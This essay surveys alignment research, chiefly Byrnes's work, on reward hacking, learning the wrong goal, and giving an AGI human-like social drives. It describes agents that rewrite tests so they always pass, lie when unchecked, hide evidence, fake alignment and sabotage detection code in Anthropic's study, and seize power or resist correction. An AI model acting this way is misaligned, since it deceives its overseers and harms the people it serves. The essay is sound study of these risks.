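Suppose a programmer rewards an agent for writing code that passes a set of tests, and the agent replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. This is reward hacking, because the reward function gives a high score to something the programmer doesn't want.

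In goal misgeneralisation, the agent's learned goal departs from the reward function. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) takes its clearest examples from people. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. Her brain's reward function rewards drinking, but drinking conflicts with her learned values, so she changes the reward to match them. This is good for her, but a programmer whose agent did the same would have an agent that had acquired a goal of its own and edited its reward function to match.

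Lying can come from reward hacking or from learning the wrong goal. If undetected lies earn reward and the agent learns to tell them, it is hacking the reward. But even if the overseers catch every lie during training, the agent might learn to avoid annoying people instead of learning to be honest. It will then lie to avoid annoying someone who can't check what it says, although the reward function made no mistakes in training. Better detection would help with reward hacking but not with this second agent, which needs training in situations where the truth annoys people and honesty still earns more reward than lying.

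Both remedies correct the agent after it has acted. Byrnes points out that this is too late if the agent has copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its own reward function.

### When a higher score means a worse result

Written rewards are usually proxies for what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that these rewards often mix things people value for their own sake with things people believe will lead to those things. For example, a designer who wants an agent to help people might reward it for making them smile. It would be useful to know when a proxy is safe, meaning that scoring higher on it can never make the true reward worse.

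Skalse, Howe and colleagues answered this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

$$\hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and lowers the true reward.

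Take an agent that makes a single choice:

| Action | True reward | Proxy (smiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 3 | 3 |
| Flatter | 1 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three actions correctly, but it is still hackable. An agent that helps half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 1.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it switches to flattering every time, its proxy score rises to 2 but its true reward falls to 1.

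Skalse and colleagues proved that hackable proxies are almost unavoidable when the agent can use any stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state), including policies that choose actions at random. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes that both rewards are Markov and that the designer judges policies by expected discounted return in one fixed environment. A rescaled copy of the true reward is unhackable, and so is the true reward with potential-based shaping added.

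The reason is geometric. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state. If each possible set of weights is a point on a map, each reward function is a slope over that map. Unless the two slopes rise in exactly the same direction, some direction leads up one and down the other, and an agent that can make small changes to its action probabilities can move that way. The theorem therefore also covers smaller sets of policies, as long as they allow small changes in every direction.

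That result no longer applies if the agent has only a finite list of policies. If the agent above can only choose between always helping, always flattering and always doing nothing, the same proxy is unhackable, because no switch between them raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. But a designer who can't state the true reward may have no way to recognise that proxy. A neural network in training also normally passes through a huge number of policies that choose partly at random.

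Even a hackable proxy may do no harm, because the theorem shows only that a bad switch exists, not that training will make it. In the table, always helping scores highest on both measures, so an agent that finds the best policy for the proxy does what the designer wanted. But if helping is hard to learn and flattery is easy, the agent may get stuck on flattery.

### Learning the reward too well, or not well enough

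If the proxy's highest score comes from something harmful, more learning makes matters worse. Byrnes describes this dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). As an agent learns, its desires match the reward function more closely, including the function's errors. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the agent may come to like the idea of kidnapping people's families to get that approval. A designer who limits this learning avoids some of the errors, but is left with whatever desires the agent has at that point.

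Stopping training early would work only if the agent learned the intended desire first. The method works elsewhere in machine learning because a network often learns the broad pattern in its data before the noise. Byrnes doubts that "don't mislead people" is simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require an agent to keep track of what others believe. He expects the agent to learn the bad version first, because it is directly connected to something the agent can observe, people's annoyance. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire. For example, if an agent makes 100 misleading statements and its overseers object to 40, their annoyance accounts perfectly for which ones brought a penalty, whereas being misleading doesn't, because all 100 were misleading.

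Designers could instead block only certain changes. They might find the agent's concept of human flourishing, make it strongly desirable, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. (The compassion circuit that Byrnes proposes is also selective, because it stops learning when no other person is present.)

An agent may also protect its desires from change. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so his brain has never learned to like them. An agent could similarly avoid situations that would change its desires, or edit its own learning rates. Whether this is good depends on what the agent wants when it starts protecting its desires, which may depend on the order of its training tasks or even on the random numbers used to set up the network.

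Byrnes considers that kind of accident a minor problem. He worries more about how an agent will apply a desire that seemed right to a situation nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent values human flourishing and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Only some of what people mean by "flourishing" favors doing so. A person would think it over and keep checking how each possibility felt. An agent without human social reactions has nothing comparable to check against, so it might pick an answer almost at random, or drop the concept and become indifferent.

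A commenter replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they acquired in training. Byrnes had anticipated this and doesn't count such cases as truly unfamiliar, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. His answer is reasonable, but it makes his worry hard to test, since any case anyone can describe today is probably similar to something already written.

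### A reward that users can adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will increasingly learn from their own experience and not from human data. If experts judge an agent's proposals in advance, the agent can't discover anything the experts fail to appreciate, so Silver and Sutton would rather reward it for measured results, such as exam marks, profits or carbon dioxide levels. They think a reward function can be corrected while it is in use.

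One measurement is too crude for an assistant that should do whatever its user wants, so they sketch a reward with two levels:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network turns measurements into a reward, for example by combining heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken.
3. The agent learns to maximise this reward.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the network changes how it selects and combines the measurements.

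A small amount of feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. If an agent told to make paperclips began to cause concern, the network could change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

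Byrnes objects that adjusting the reward is useless if every reward the network can produce is unsafe. A fitness agent could strap the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If a day's walking registers 8,000 steps and the shaker registers 80,000, any positive weight on steps favors the shaker, and a weight of zero gives the agent no credit for getting the user to walk. A more sophisticated network might rule out the shaker by counting steps only when the user's pulse rises with them, but the agent could still score well by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise.

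User feedback is itself visible behaviour, so the concealment argument applies to it as well. If complaints lower the reward, the agent gains by preventing them, and if satisfaction raises it, the agent gains by extracting reports of satisfaction. A capable agent that expected its user to step in would plan for this. Byrnes therefore expects trial and error to keep working on weaker agents, and to fail suddenly once an agent is good enough at planning to hide what it is doing.

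He asks readers to write down a reward of this kind and promises to explain how an agent could game it. This is a reasonable challenge, but it doesn't prove that every such reward is unsafe. He also thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, though he expects it to look very different from Silver and Sutton's. Their proposal seems most useful for agents whose mistakes are visible and reversible, so the user can correct the reward in time.

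### Does the agent have to want reward?

Much of this discussion assumes that an agent's desires end up close to its reward function. Alex Turner disputed that in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In his view, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came before it, and an agent needn't know or care about the signal. A robot rewarded for watering plants might come to want healthy plants. It wouldn't particularly want to seize control of its reward unless it had already tried something like that and been rewarded for it.

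This is a good reason not to assume that a trained agent will pursue reward as its goal. It is a weaker reply to the concealment argument, which Byrnes says doesn't depend on that assumption. If undetected lies bring reward, the learning algorithm strengthens lying, whatever the agent thinks it is doing. A robot that wanted only healthy plants could also have a reason to deceive an owner who was about to turn off the water.

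Turner's point does suggest how good early habits might last. Suppose the agent in the first example starts out lying in 10 of every 1,000 conversations, 5 in the checked half and 5 in the unchecked half. If it can't yet tell which conversations are checked, it loses 2 points per lie on average and soon almost stops lying. By the time it can recognise an unchecked conversation, it may have rarely lied in one and have no habit of doing so. If it has also come to value honesty, it may avoid situations that would weaken that value, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes.

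Byrnes thinks it would be very hard to keep an agent's record that clean. An agent can move by small steps from not mentioning a borderline problem, to making its work hard to check, to hiding evidence of what it did, and overseers are bound to reward some of the early steps by mistake. He later added that this argument isn't decisive, because good AI assistants might stop an agent before it went far.

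More varied training could also weaken the protection that good habits provide. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare agents that reason about how to get reward with agents that simply behave in ways that earn it. The more diverse the training, the more likely the reasoning agents were to prevail, even when they were very rare at the start. Presumably this is because a habit such as watering plants earns reward in only one type of task, while reasoning about reward helps in all of them. Since the model is simplified, the result is a reason for concern about broad training but not an estimate of the risk.

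An agent could also end up wanting something closely related to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several such motives are at least as plausible as wanting reward itself and carry different risks. A designer who tests only for an interest in reward might miss these motives.

### Cheating in recent AI systems

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that, in its author's experience, AI systems often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this mostly on larger and harder tasks, where people are also least able to check the work, so the pattern fits the idea that training rewards work for looking good. The pattern may also arise simply because these tasks are difficult. Byrnes doesn't count obvious lies as evidence for his own prediction, because developers can see them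 and train them away.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on whether one kind of cheating leads to others. Researchers gave a pretrained language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

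The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. It behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent. This result is consistent with the model having learned where its overseers were checking, but the training may simply have failed to carry over to a different kind of task.

In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. Both versions rewarded the same cheating, so the reward alone didn't determine what the model learned from it. This supports Turner's view that reward shapes an agent without fixing its goal. Whether the model connected cheating with other misconduct probably depended on what it had read about people who cheat. An agent that had learned only from its own rewards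 would have no such associations, so telling it that cheating was allowed might make no difference.

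## Building human-like social drives into an artificial agent

If an agent learns only from its rewards, programmers have to build the source of its kindness into the reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes considers how they might do this by adapting Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He describes the result as a mess of ideas in great need of scrutiny.

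### An open slot in the code

Byrnes imagines that a research group has worked out how the human cortex learns and has built a brain-like AGI. The source code has a slot for a reward function, and the group asks him what to put there. The system is already powerful, and it lies and cheats to get something close to its reward. The programmers know this but can't fix it. Training takes so little computing power that governments would struggle to track it, and other groups will catch up within a year or two, perhaps months. Attempts to pause AI development have failed.

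He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction and is looking for the least hopeless plan. The short deadline rules out some otherwise sensible options, such as raising one AGI at a human pace and waiting 20 years to see how it turns out.

Byrnes says in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that such an agent will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Even if they learned how, competition between developers might discourage its use.

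He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but drop the two hostile streams, Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. The simplest way to do this is to fix the friend-or-enemy term at a positive value. In the earlier example, Maya's disappointment at failing her driving test was worth −0.6 to a close friend and +0.6 to a rival. With the term fixed, her disappointment would be worth −0.6 to the AGI even if she were working against it.

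Removing spite could have side effects. Byrnes thinks the AGI could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims, but it might misread people. The compassion circuit interprets another person's feelings through the observer's own, so an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in others. Byrnes suggests that the AGI may need a trace of spite, perhaps only during training.

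A commenter doubts that designers can separate friendship from enmity, arguing that whatever produces the first also tends to produce the second, and that the two would be harder to separate in a more capable system. Byrnes now suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle friends and enemies, which would make the hostile drive easier to leave out. Both views are guesses, because nobody has found either group of cells.

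### Why sympathy needs a counterweight

Sympathy Reward leads to a consequentialist desire, which is a desire about how the world ends up. The agent wants people to feel pleasure and not to suffer. A powerful planner might go further than giving everyone heroin, and replace people with "hedonium", a hypothetical material arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes grants that some futures would be worse, but thinks the vast majority of people would reject this one.

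Byrnes doesn't know how to make a brain-like AGI pursue a better but more complicated goal stated in words, such as what people would want if they knew more. The simpler goals he might be able to install lead to bad behavior. An agent that wants people to be pleased with its answers now will flatter them, and one that wants them to be pleased in the long run has a reason to seize power and brainwash them.

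He therefore wants the AGI to have desires about its own conduct as well, such as being honest and respecting other people's wishes. In humans, he thinks, these grow out of Approval Reward. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) describes how they work. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex considers tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. If the plan worked, the real Hugh would be impressed. But the Hugh Alex imagines while considering the plan knows about the trick and is appalled, so the plan feels bad before Alex has done anything.

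In the 2010s, Paul Christiano hoped to build AI that worked in a similar way. An agent that tries to win a person's good opinion can gain by deceiving them, but not if it submits each plan to the person's present judgement, because the person would reject a plan to deceive them. No human could check the billions of plans such an agent would consider, so it needs a learned stand-in for the person. Byrnes thinks Alex's imagined Hugh is such a stand-in, and that it shows Christiano's idea is compatible with high general intelligence.

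This approach has two problems that Byrnes hasn't solved. The imagined Hugh may come to differ from the real one, and he can't judge what the real one wouldn't understand. For example, if an AGI is considering a nanotechnology technique that Hugh has never heard of, the imagined Hugh has no opinion on whether it is safe. A commenter added that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he has no alignment plan, and that he studies pride because it shows something a brain can do.

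### Turning the circuit into software

Programmers who wanted to build the compassion circuit would need at least these parts:

| Part | What they could use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | Existing classifiers for faces and speech | A reliable way to recognise people known only through text or data |
| Reading feelings | The AGI's own emotions, or labelled concepts in its network | A full working model of human emotions |
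| Controlling attention | A copy of the brain's method | A version for an agent without a body |
| Timing the learning | A predictor that stops learning during thoughts about others | A rule for when the AGI's concepts change |
| Producing approval | Praise from people in live conversation | A way to reward honesty and not the appearance of it |

Detecting people looks like the easiest part. A learned predictor could extend the detection signal from people the AGI sees to people it is only thinking about, as Byrnes believes happens in the brain. He would also give the AGI a small reward for paying attention to people, since neither drive has any effect while the AGI ignores them.

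Reading feelings is much harder. One option is to give the AGI human-like emotions, so that it forms concepts of them and applies those concepts to others. Another is to let it watch a lot of video until it learns concepts that predict how people behave, then find the ones in its network that correspond to emotions and label them. Byrnes thinks that writing the concepts by hand would miss the point, because the hard part is how an emotion connects with everything else in the world, and the AGI has to learn that.

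He leans toward labelling, but that also has a problem, because a label may pick out the wrong concept. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* raises the question of how programmers would know that they had found the concept of human flourishing rather than that of a person saying the words "human flourishing". Similarly, a label for "person who looks sad" would fit nearly all the same videos as one for "person who is sad", and an AGI rewarded through it might just make people hide their tears.

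The choice also affects when the predictors should learn. In Byrnes's account of the brain, the predictor learns from the person's own body and stops learning when the person thinks about someone else. An AGI with its own emotions could do the same, because those emotions would keep supplying corrections. If it has only labels, people have to supply the corrections, and someone must decide when to stop.

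An AGI can learn sympathy from video but not the wish for approval, because the people in a video aren't thinking about the AGI. To teach the wish for approval, Byrnes imagines ordinary conversations in which a person sets a problem, the AGI solves it and the person says "great!" Programmers could use a classifier that recognises particular people to choose whom the AGI admires. Whoever made that choice would have a lot of influence over what the AGI came to value.

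### Whom the drives would cover

Byrnes worries that an AGI could fail to recognize people as people and be as indifferent to them as most of us are to bacteria. He also worries that it could mistake teddy bears for people and use resources that real people needed on the toys' welfare.

Better detectors would help, but they determine only what the AGI cares about at first. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that friends care. Byrnes also speculates that adults in the Near East once responded to realistic images as if they were alive, and fed and dressed their statues, until the culture gradually changed around 1300–800 BC. If he is right, culture changed what people's instincts responded to while the inborn detectors stayed the same.

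People also tend to shut others out when caring about them feels bad, and an AGI with the same drive would have the same motive to do so. It would often encounter people as names in a database, with no face or voice to trigger a detector. An animated character with a convincing face, however, might trigger one easily.

Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI to care about people and not animals. It would then treat animals well to the extent that people want it to, and he says people mostly do want that "when it's costless". That is a big condition, because people accept a lot of animal suffering in exchange for cheap meat.

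Concern can also fade with distance. A commenter imagines an AGI devoted to national security that gives people less weight the further they are from its own group. If weight falls with the square of the distance, someone ten times as far away counts for a hundredth as much, and if it falls with the fourth power, a ten-thousandth. Both versions of the AGI would pass a test that checked only whether it cared about foreigners at all.

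### When nobody can catch the agent

Approval Reward may work only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another. Byrnes raises this objection in an imagined debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught. An AGI clever enough to make getting caught almost impossible would have little reason to be honest. If it mainly wanted admiration, it could also alter people's brains to make them adore it.

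The optimist answers that fear of being caught isn't the main motive. Byrnes dislikes being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct. As with Dan and the wallet, that pride could keep him honest even when nobody would find out. People also care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, and they can't win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it.

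This is one scrupulous man's introspection, and a commenter suggests that his confidence that he is right may include an expectation that others will eventually agree. The pessimist adds that pride may need real experience of approval and disapproval to keep it stable, since people often start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist hopes that this need depends on a parameter that programmers could change in an AGI.

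History offers little reassurance and no clear cases on either side, because no human has ever had the kind of power over everyone else that a superintelligence might have. The optimist's example is Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, "stayed pretty sane and humble". But Lee's government detained some opponents without trial, and he still had to consider voters, colleagues and stronger countries.

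A commenter on Byrnes's post about Alex and Hugh suspects that human decency depends on human limits, such as limited intelligence. Developers could limit an AI in the same way, but someone else could copy the design and remove the limit. According to the 2025 paper *Alignment is social*, the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. If people act this way largely because of courts, gossip and elections, an AGI with one person's drives and no society able to restrain it would lack much of what keeps people decent.

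Byrnes concludes that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in an agent whose pride formed in a particular way.

### Outcomes against conduct

Even if pride does hold, sympathy would still give the AGI a desire about outcomes alongside its desires about conduct. When an agent's rules block a harmful plan, it may find the most similar plan that the rules allow, a problem called the nearest unblocked strategy. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AGI that wants hedonium and wants to respect social norms. Over many years, it might shift the norms, perhaps without meaning to, until they permitted hedonium.

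The optimist replies that desires about conduct needn't be short-sighted. An AGI that took pride in respecting people could notice that its actions were slowly changing what people valued, and disapprove. The pessimist objects that these desires were supposed to be safe because they aren't about outcomes, yet the optimist now relies on them to protect the long-term outcome too. The optimist suggests that the AGI might think of its life as a story, in which being cooperative today and helping bring about a good future both make it a character it would like to be.

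The optimist also argues that there must be a workable balance. If Sympathy Reward is strong enough, it crushes everything else, and if it is weak enough, it does nothing, so some setting in between should be useful and safe. A small calculation shows how this could go wrong. Let ordinary life give a person 0.3 units of pleasure and a permanent drug 1 unit, and let $s$ be the strength of the AGI's sympathy. Imagined admirers add 0.5 to the value of helping the person in ordinary ways and take 2 away from drugging them. The AGI prefers the drug if

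$$s - 2 > 0.3s + 0.5$$

which requires $s$ to be above about 3.6. Now let the plan cover ten people. If sympathy adds up across people but the admirers' reaction stays the same, the condition becomes

$$10s - 2 > 3s + 0.5$$

and the threshold falls to about 0.36. A strength of 1 would then be safe for an AGI looking after one person and disastrous for one looking after ten. Human sympathy doesn't seem to add up like this, since few people feel ten times worse about ten victims than about one. Programmers might have to copy that limit too, even though it looks like a defect.

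Byrnes no longer thinks the conflict is insoluble in principle, though nobody knows the right setting. Ordinary people wouldn't force someone into a machine that gave them endless pleasant experiences, so humans seem to manage the balance, at least in the short term. His pessimist doubts this will last as technology makes pleasure easier to produce.

### Correcting an agent without corrupting it

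Human drives are supposed to last a lifetime, but an AGI's world and understanding could change much faster than ours. Byrnes describes two resulting dilemmas and calls both options in each intuitively unacceptable.

Programmers face a dilemma in giving an AGI a gut reaction to other people's pain. Suppose they find the AGI's concept of someone being in pain and attach a punishment to it. If they keep correcting the reaction using what people report, and a new drug stops people from reporting pain without stopping the pain, the AGI will learn to be satisfied when people merely stop reporting it. If they stop the corrections before that happens, the AGI may reorganise its idea of pain as it learns more about brains, and the labelled pattern may no longer be active when people suffer.

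The other dilemma is whether to fix the AGI's values. If programmers don't fix a value such as "torture is bad", they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do fix it, they prevent moral progress and make the AGI brittle, because a value stated in today's terms may make little sense after such changes.

Byrnes leans toward continuing to correct the AGI and leaving its values open to change, because people already live this way. He hopes the AGI will use foresight to protect the values it cares about. A commenter similarly favors an AI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead and refuses those that would end in torture. But Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that continued correction tends to teach an agent the errors in its reward function.

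He has given up one of his reasons for liking the alternative, which was that he associated stopping an agent's corrections with making it less ruthless. He now thinks that stopping them by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. It matters more that the reward responds to the right thing, such as the belief that someone is happy.

### Two routes to pride

If desires about conduct come from pride, a designer needs to know what makes an agent proud of some traits and not others. Byrnes describes two ways an agent can come to take pride in a trait, using the example of Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

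In the person-first route, Bob's friends or favorite celebrities admire people who know about wine, and he comes to take pride in knowing about it, much as Dan came to take pride in being honest.

In the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving wine. When he hears someone talk about it with enthusiasm, some of his pleasure attaches to the speaker, whom he begins to admire. Approval Reward then makes him proud to be the kind of person the speaker would like. Bob's delight in wine may also leak directly into his sense of how others feel about him when he shares it. Byrnes used to explain this leak as a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. A clever AGI would soon correct that mistake, so Byrnes now hopes the leak is some kind of cross-talk between thoughts that persists even after the mistake is corrected. He isn't sure, and considers this an important question to settle.

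With the person-first route, programmers can choose whom an AGI admires, say Hugh, but not which of Hugh's reactions it learns from. Hugh will sometimes praise an answer that only looks honest, so the AGI is likely to learn to make a good impression. Byrnes expects it to end up with an ordinary craving for status, and to lie and cheat when that helps.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, starting from a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding. These desires alone don't make an agent safer, because any agent with goals benefits from being less confused. But Byrnes thinks they can turn into pride in being honest and clear with other people, which is how he explains his own scruples about honesty. He acknowledges that building an AGI in his own likeness may appeal to him partly because it is familiar.

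The last step is doubtful, because many people who love understanding things aren't especially honest. A scientist can be fascinated by a problem and still exaggerate a result. Byrnes himself says that someone who knew about algorithms but not about humans would never propose such a convoluted way to make a machine honest. His pessimist finds that terrifying, while his optimist takes it as a sign that researchers have missed a simpler theory that would cover this case.

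### An agent that wants to understand

Byrnes tentatively favors an AGI that is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would try to work out how to protect the world from a hostile superintelligence, and discuss the options with people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the other plans he has considered even less.

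Byrnes judges plans by whether programmers could produce the motive, whether the result would remove the danger in time, and whether people would go along with it. He thinks this plan does best on the last test, since even people who dismiss the danger might be willing to ask an honest AGI what it expects. It does worse on removing the danger, because he believes any real solution will involve something drastic and unwelcome, and people may not believe an AGI that says so. The AGI could earn trust by making accurate forecasts, or it could be extremely persuasive, which would be dangerous if its motives were wrong.

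The AGI also has to care about the future by the right amount, because it will spend its time on unimportant questions if it cares too little and escape to deal with the problem itself if it cares too much. Byrnes thinks an AGI designed to act alone could probably stop dangerous rivals, but everyone would then have to live with its idea of a good future. He also considered a helpful assistant that does what people ask, but he expects it to become a flatterer, because most people don't think it's kind or helpful to keep pressing someone who is mistaken.

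### No body, no childhood, no equals

Byrnes warns against copying human instincts unchanged, because they have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. Two people who read each other's faces learn from thousands of small reactions a day. An AGI that thought 100 times as fast as a person would experience a ten-minute wait for a reply as nearly 17 hours. Nearly all the approval it experienced would be imagined, with little real approval to correct what it imagined.

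A commenter on the post about Alex and Hugh asks what would happen if an AI sought approval from other AIs instead of humans. Thousands of copies of an AGI could admire one another, as teenagers do. A classifier that counted only chosen human faces as sources of approval would prevent this at first, but perhaps not after the AI's reaction had spread to thoughts about anyone who seemed like a person.

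Human social drives have also led people to be cruel. National Geographic reports that researchers trace both extreme altruism and cruelty to our evolutionary past. Fixing the friend-or-enemy term would remove the pleasure of seeing enemies suffer. But Byrnes would keep Approval Reward, so an AGI that admired cruel people could still become proud of cruelty without feeling hostile toward anyone.

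Byrnes replies that an AGI doesn't have to resemble the average human. If any humans can bring about a good future, then a sufficiently similar AGI should be able to as well, and if none can, people are doomed anyway. This argument is sound but incomplete. The people who behave best do so within societies that restrain them, so it doesn't show that their drives would be enough for an AGI that nobody could restrain.

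### Other proposals for artificial social drives

*Endogenous alignment* (2026), which endorses Byrnes's notes, relies more on unpleasant feelings. Its author observes that adults mostly keep themselves in line through fear, shame or guilt, though a few come to live in harmony with their values and no longer need these feelings. Current training methods shape an AI's behavior without giving it any motive to stay good, and the author names a group, Softmax, that is trying to supply instincts that would provide one. The author concedes that shame has a weakness, since hiding a misdeed can relieve it, just as making amends can.

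An earlier proposal, *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, starts from what people want instead of how they feel. People constantly simulate those around them, and it often feels good to do what they expect others to want, even for a stranger. This drive avoids the worst result of sympathy, because an agent with it would have no reason to drug someone who didn't want to be drugged. The hypothesis also suggests that an AI able to simulate human preferences would already have most of what it needs. That seems too hopeful, because a skilled con artist can simulate people's preferences well without wanting to fulfill them.

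In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (2025), Tennant and colleagues propose combining built-in and learned rewards. They accept that fixed moral rewards are simple and can't adapt to different users, so they would add a learned model of each user's moral preferences. People can inspect the fixed part, and it could limit the harm if a user's preferences were cruel. Byrnes's design has no comparable set of values to inspect, because the AGI would develop its values from experience.

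*Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development* suggests monitoring self-other overlap as one sign that alignment has worked, but not training for it. This is sensible because overlap that developers had trained for would be weak evidence that an AI had come to care.

Some researchers question whether safe motives need to be human-like. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an AI's rules of conduct only have to produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations it meets, whatever concepts they rest on. That is a lower standard than giving a machine something like human pride, but by the essay's own account, the AI might still turn to the nearest unblocked strategy. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubts that any single-number reward would stay safe under heavy optimization, and would treat it as one safeguard among several.

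William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose making AIs risk-averse, so that they prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over. A commenter on Byrnes's notes argued that such an AI could safely help prevent a hostile superintelligence. Byrnes replied with a case in which rebelling has a 50% chance of success, honest advice works only if people follow it, and the AI loses everything if its choice fails. A successful rebellion is worth at least as much to the AI as successful advice, so the AI will prefer to give advice only if people are more than 50% likely to follow it. The commenter suggested letting the AI make the decisions, so that people couldn't reject good advice. Byrnes answered that such an AI would already be free and wouldn't need to rebel.

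Byrnes's next project is to study why some people are honest and respect others' wishes while others flatter or bully. He suspects that much of the difference comes from genes that set the strengths of the same few drives. If he could work out which strengths lead to which kinds of character, programmers would have some guidance on how strong to make sympathy in an AGI. A commenter who had spent some time on the same question warned him that little research connects personality to genes or brain circuits, and that he might have to start almost from scratch.
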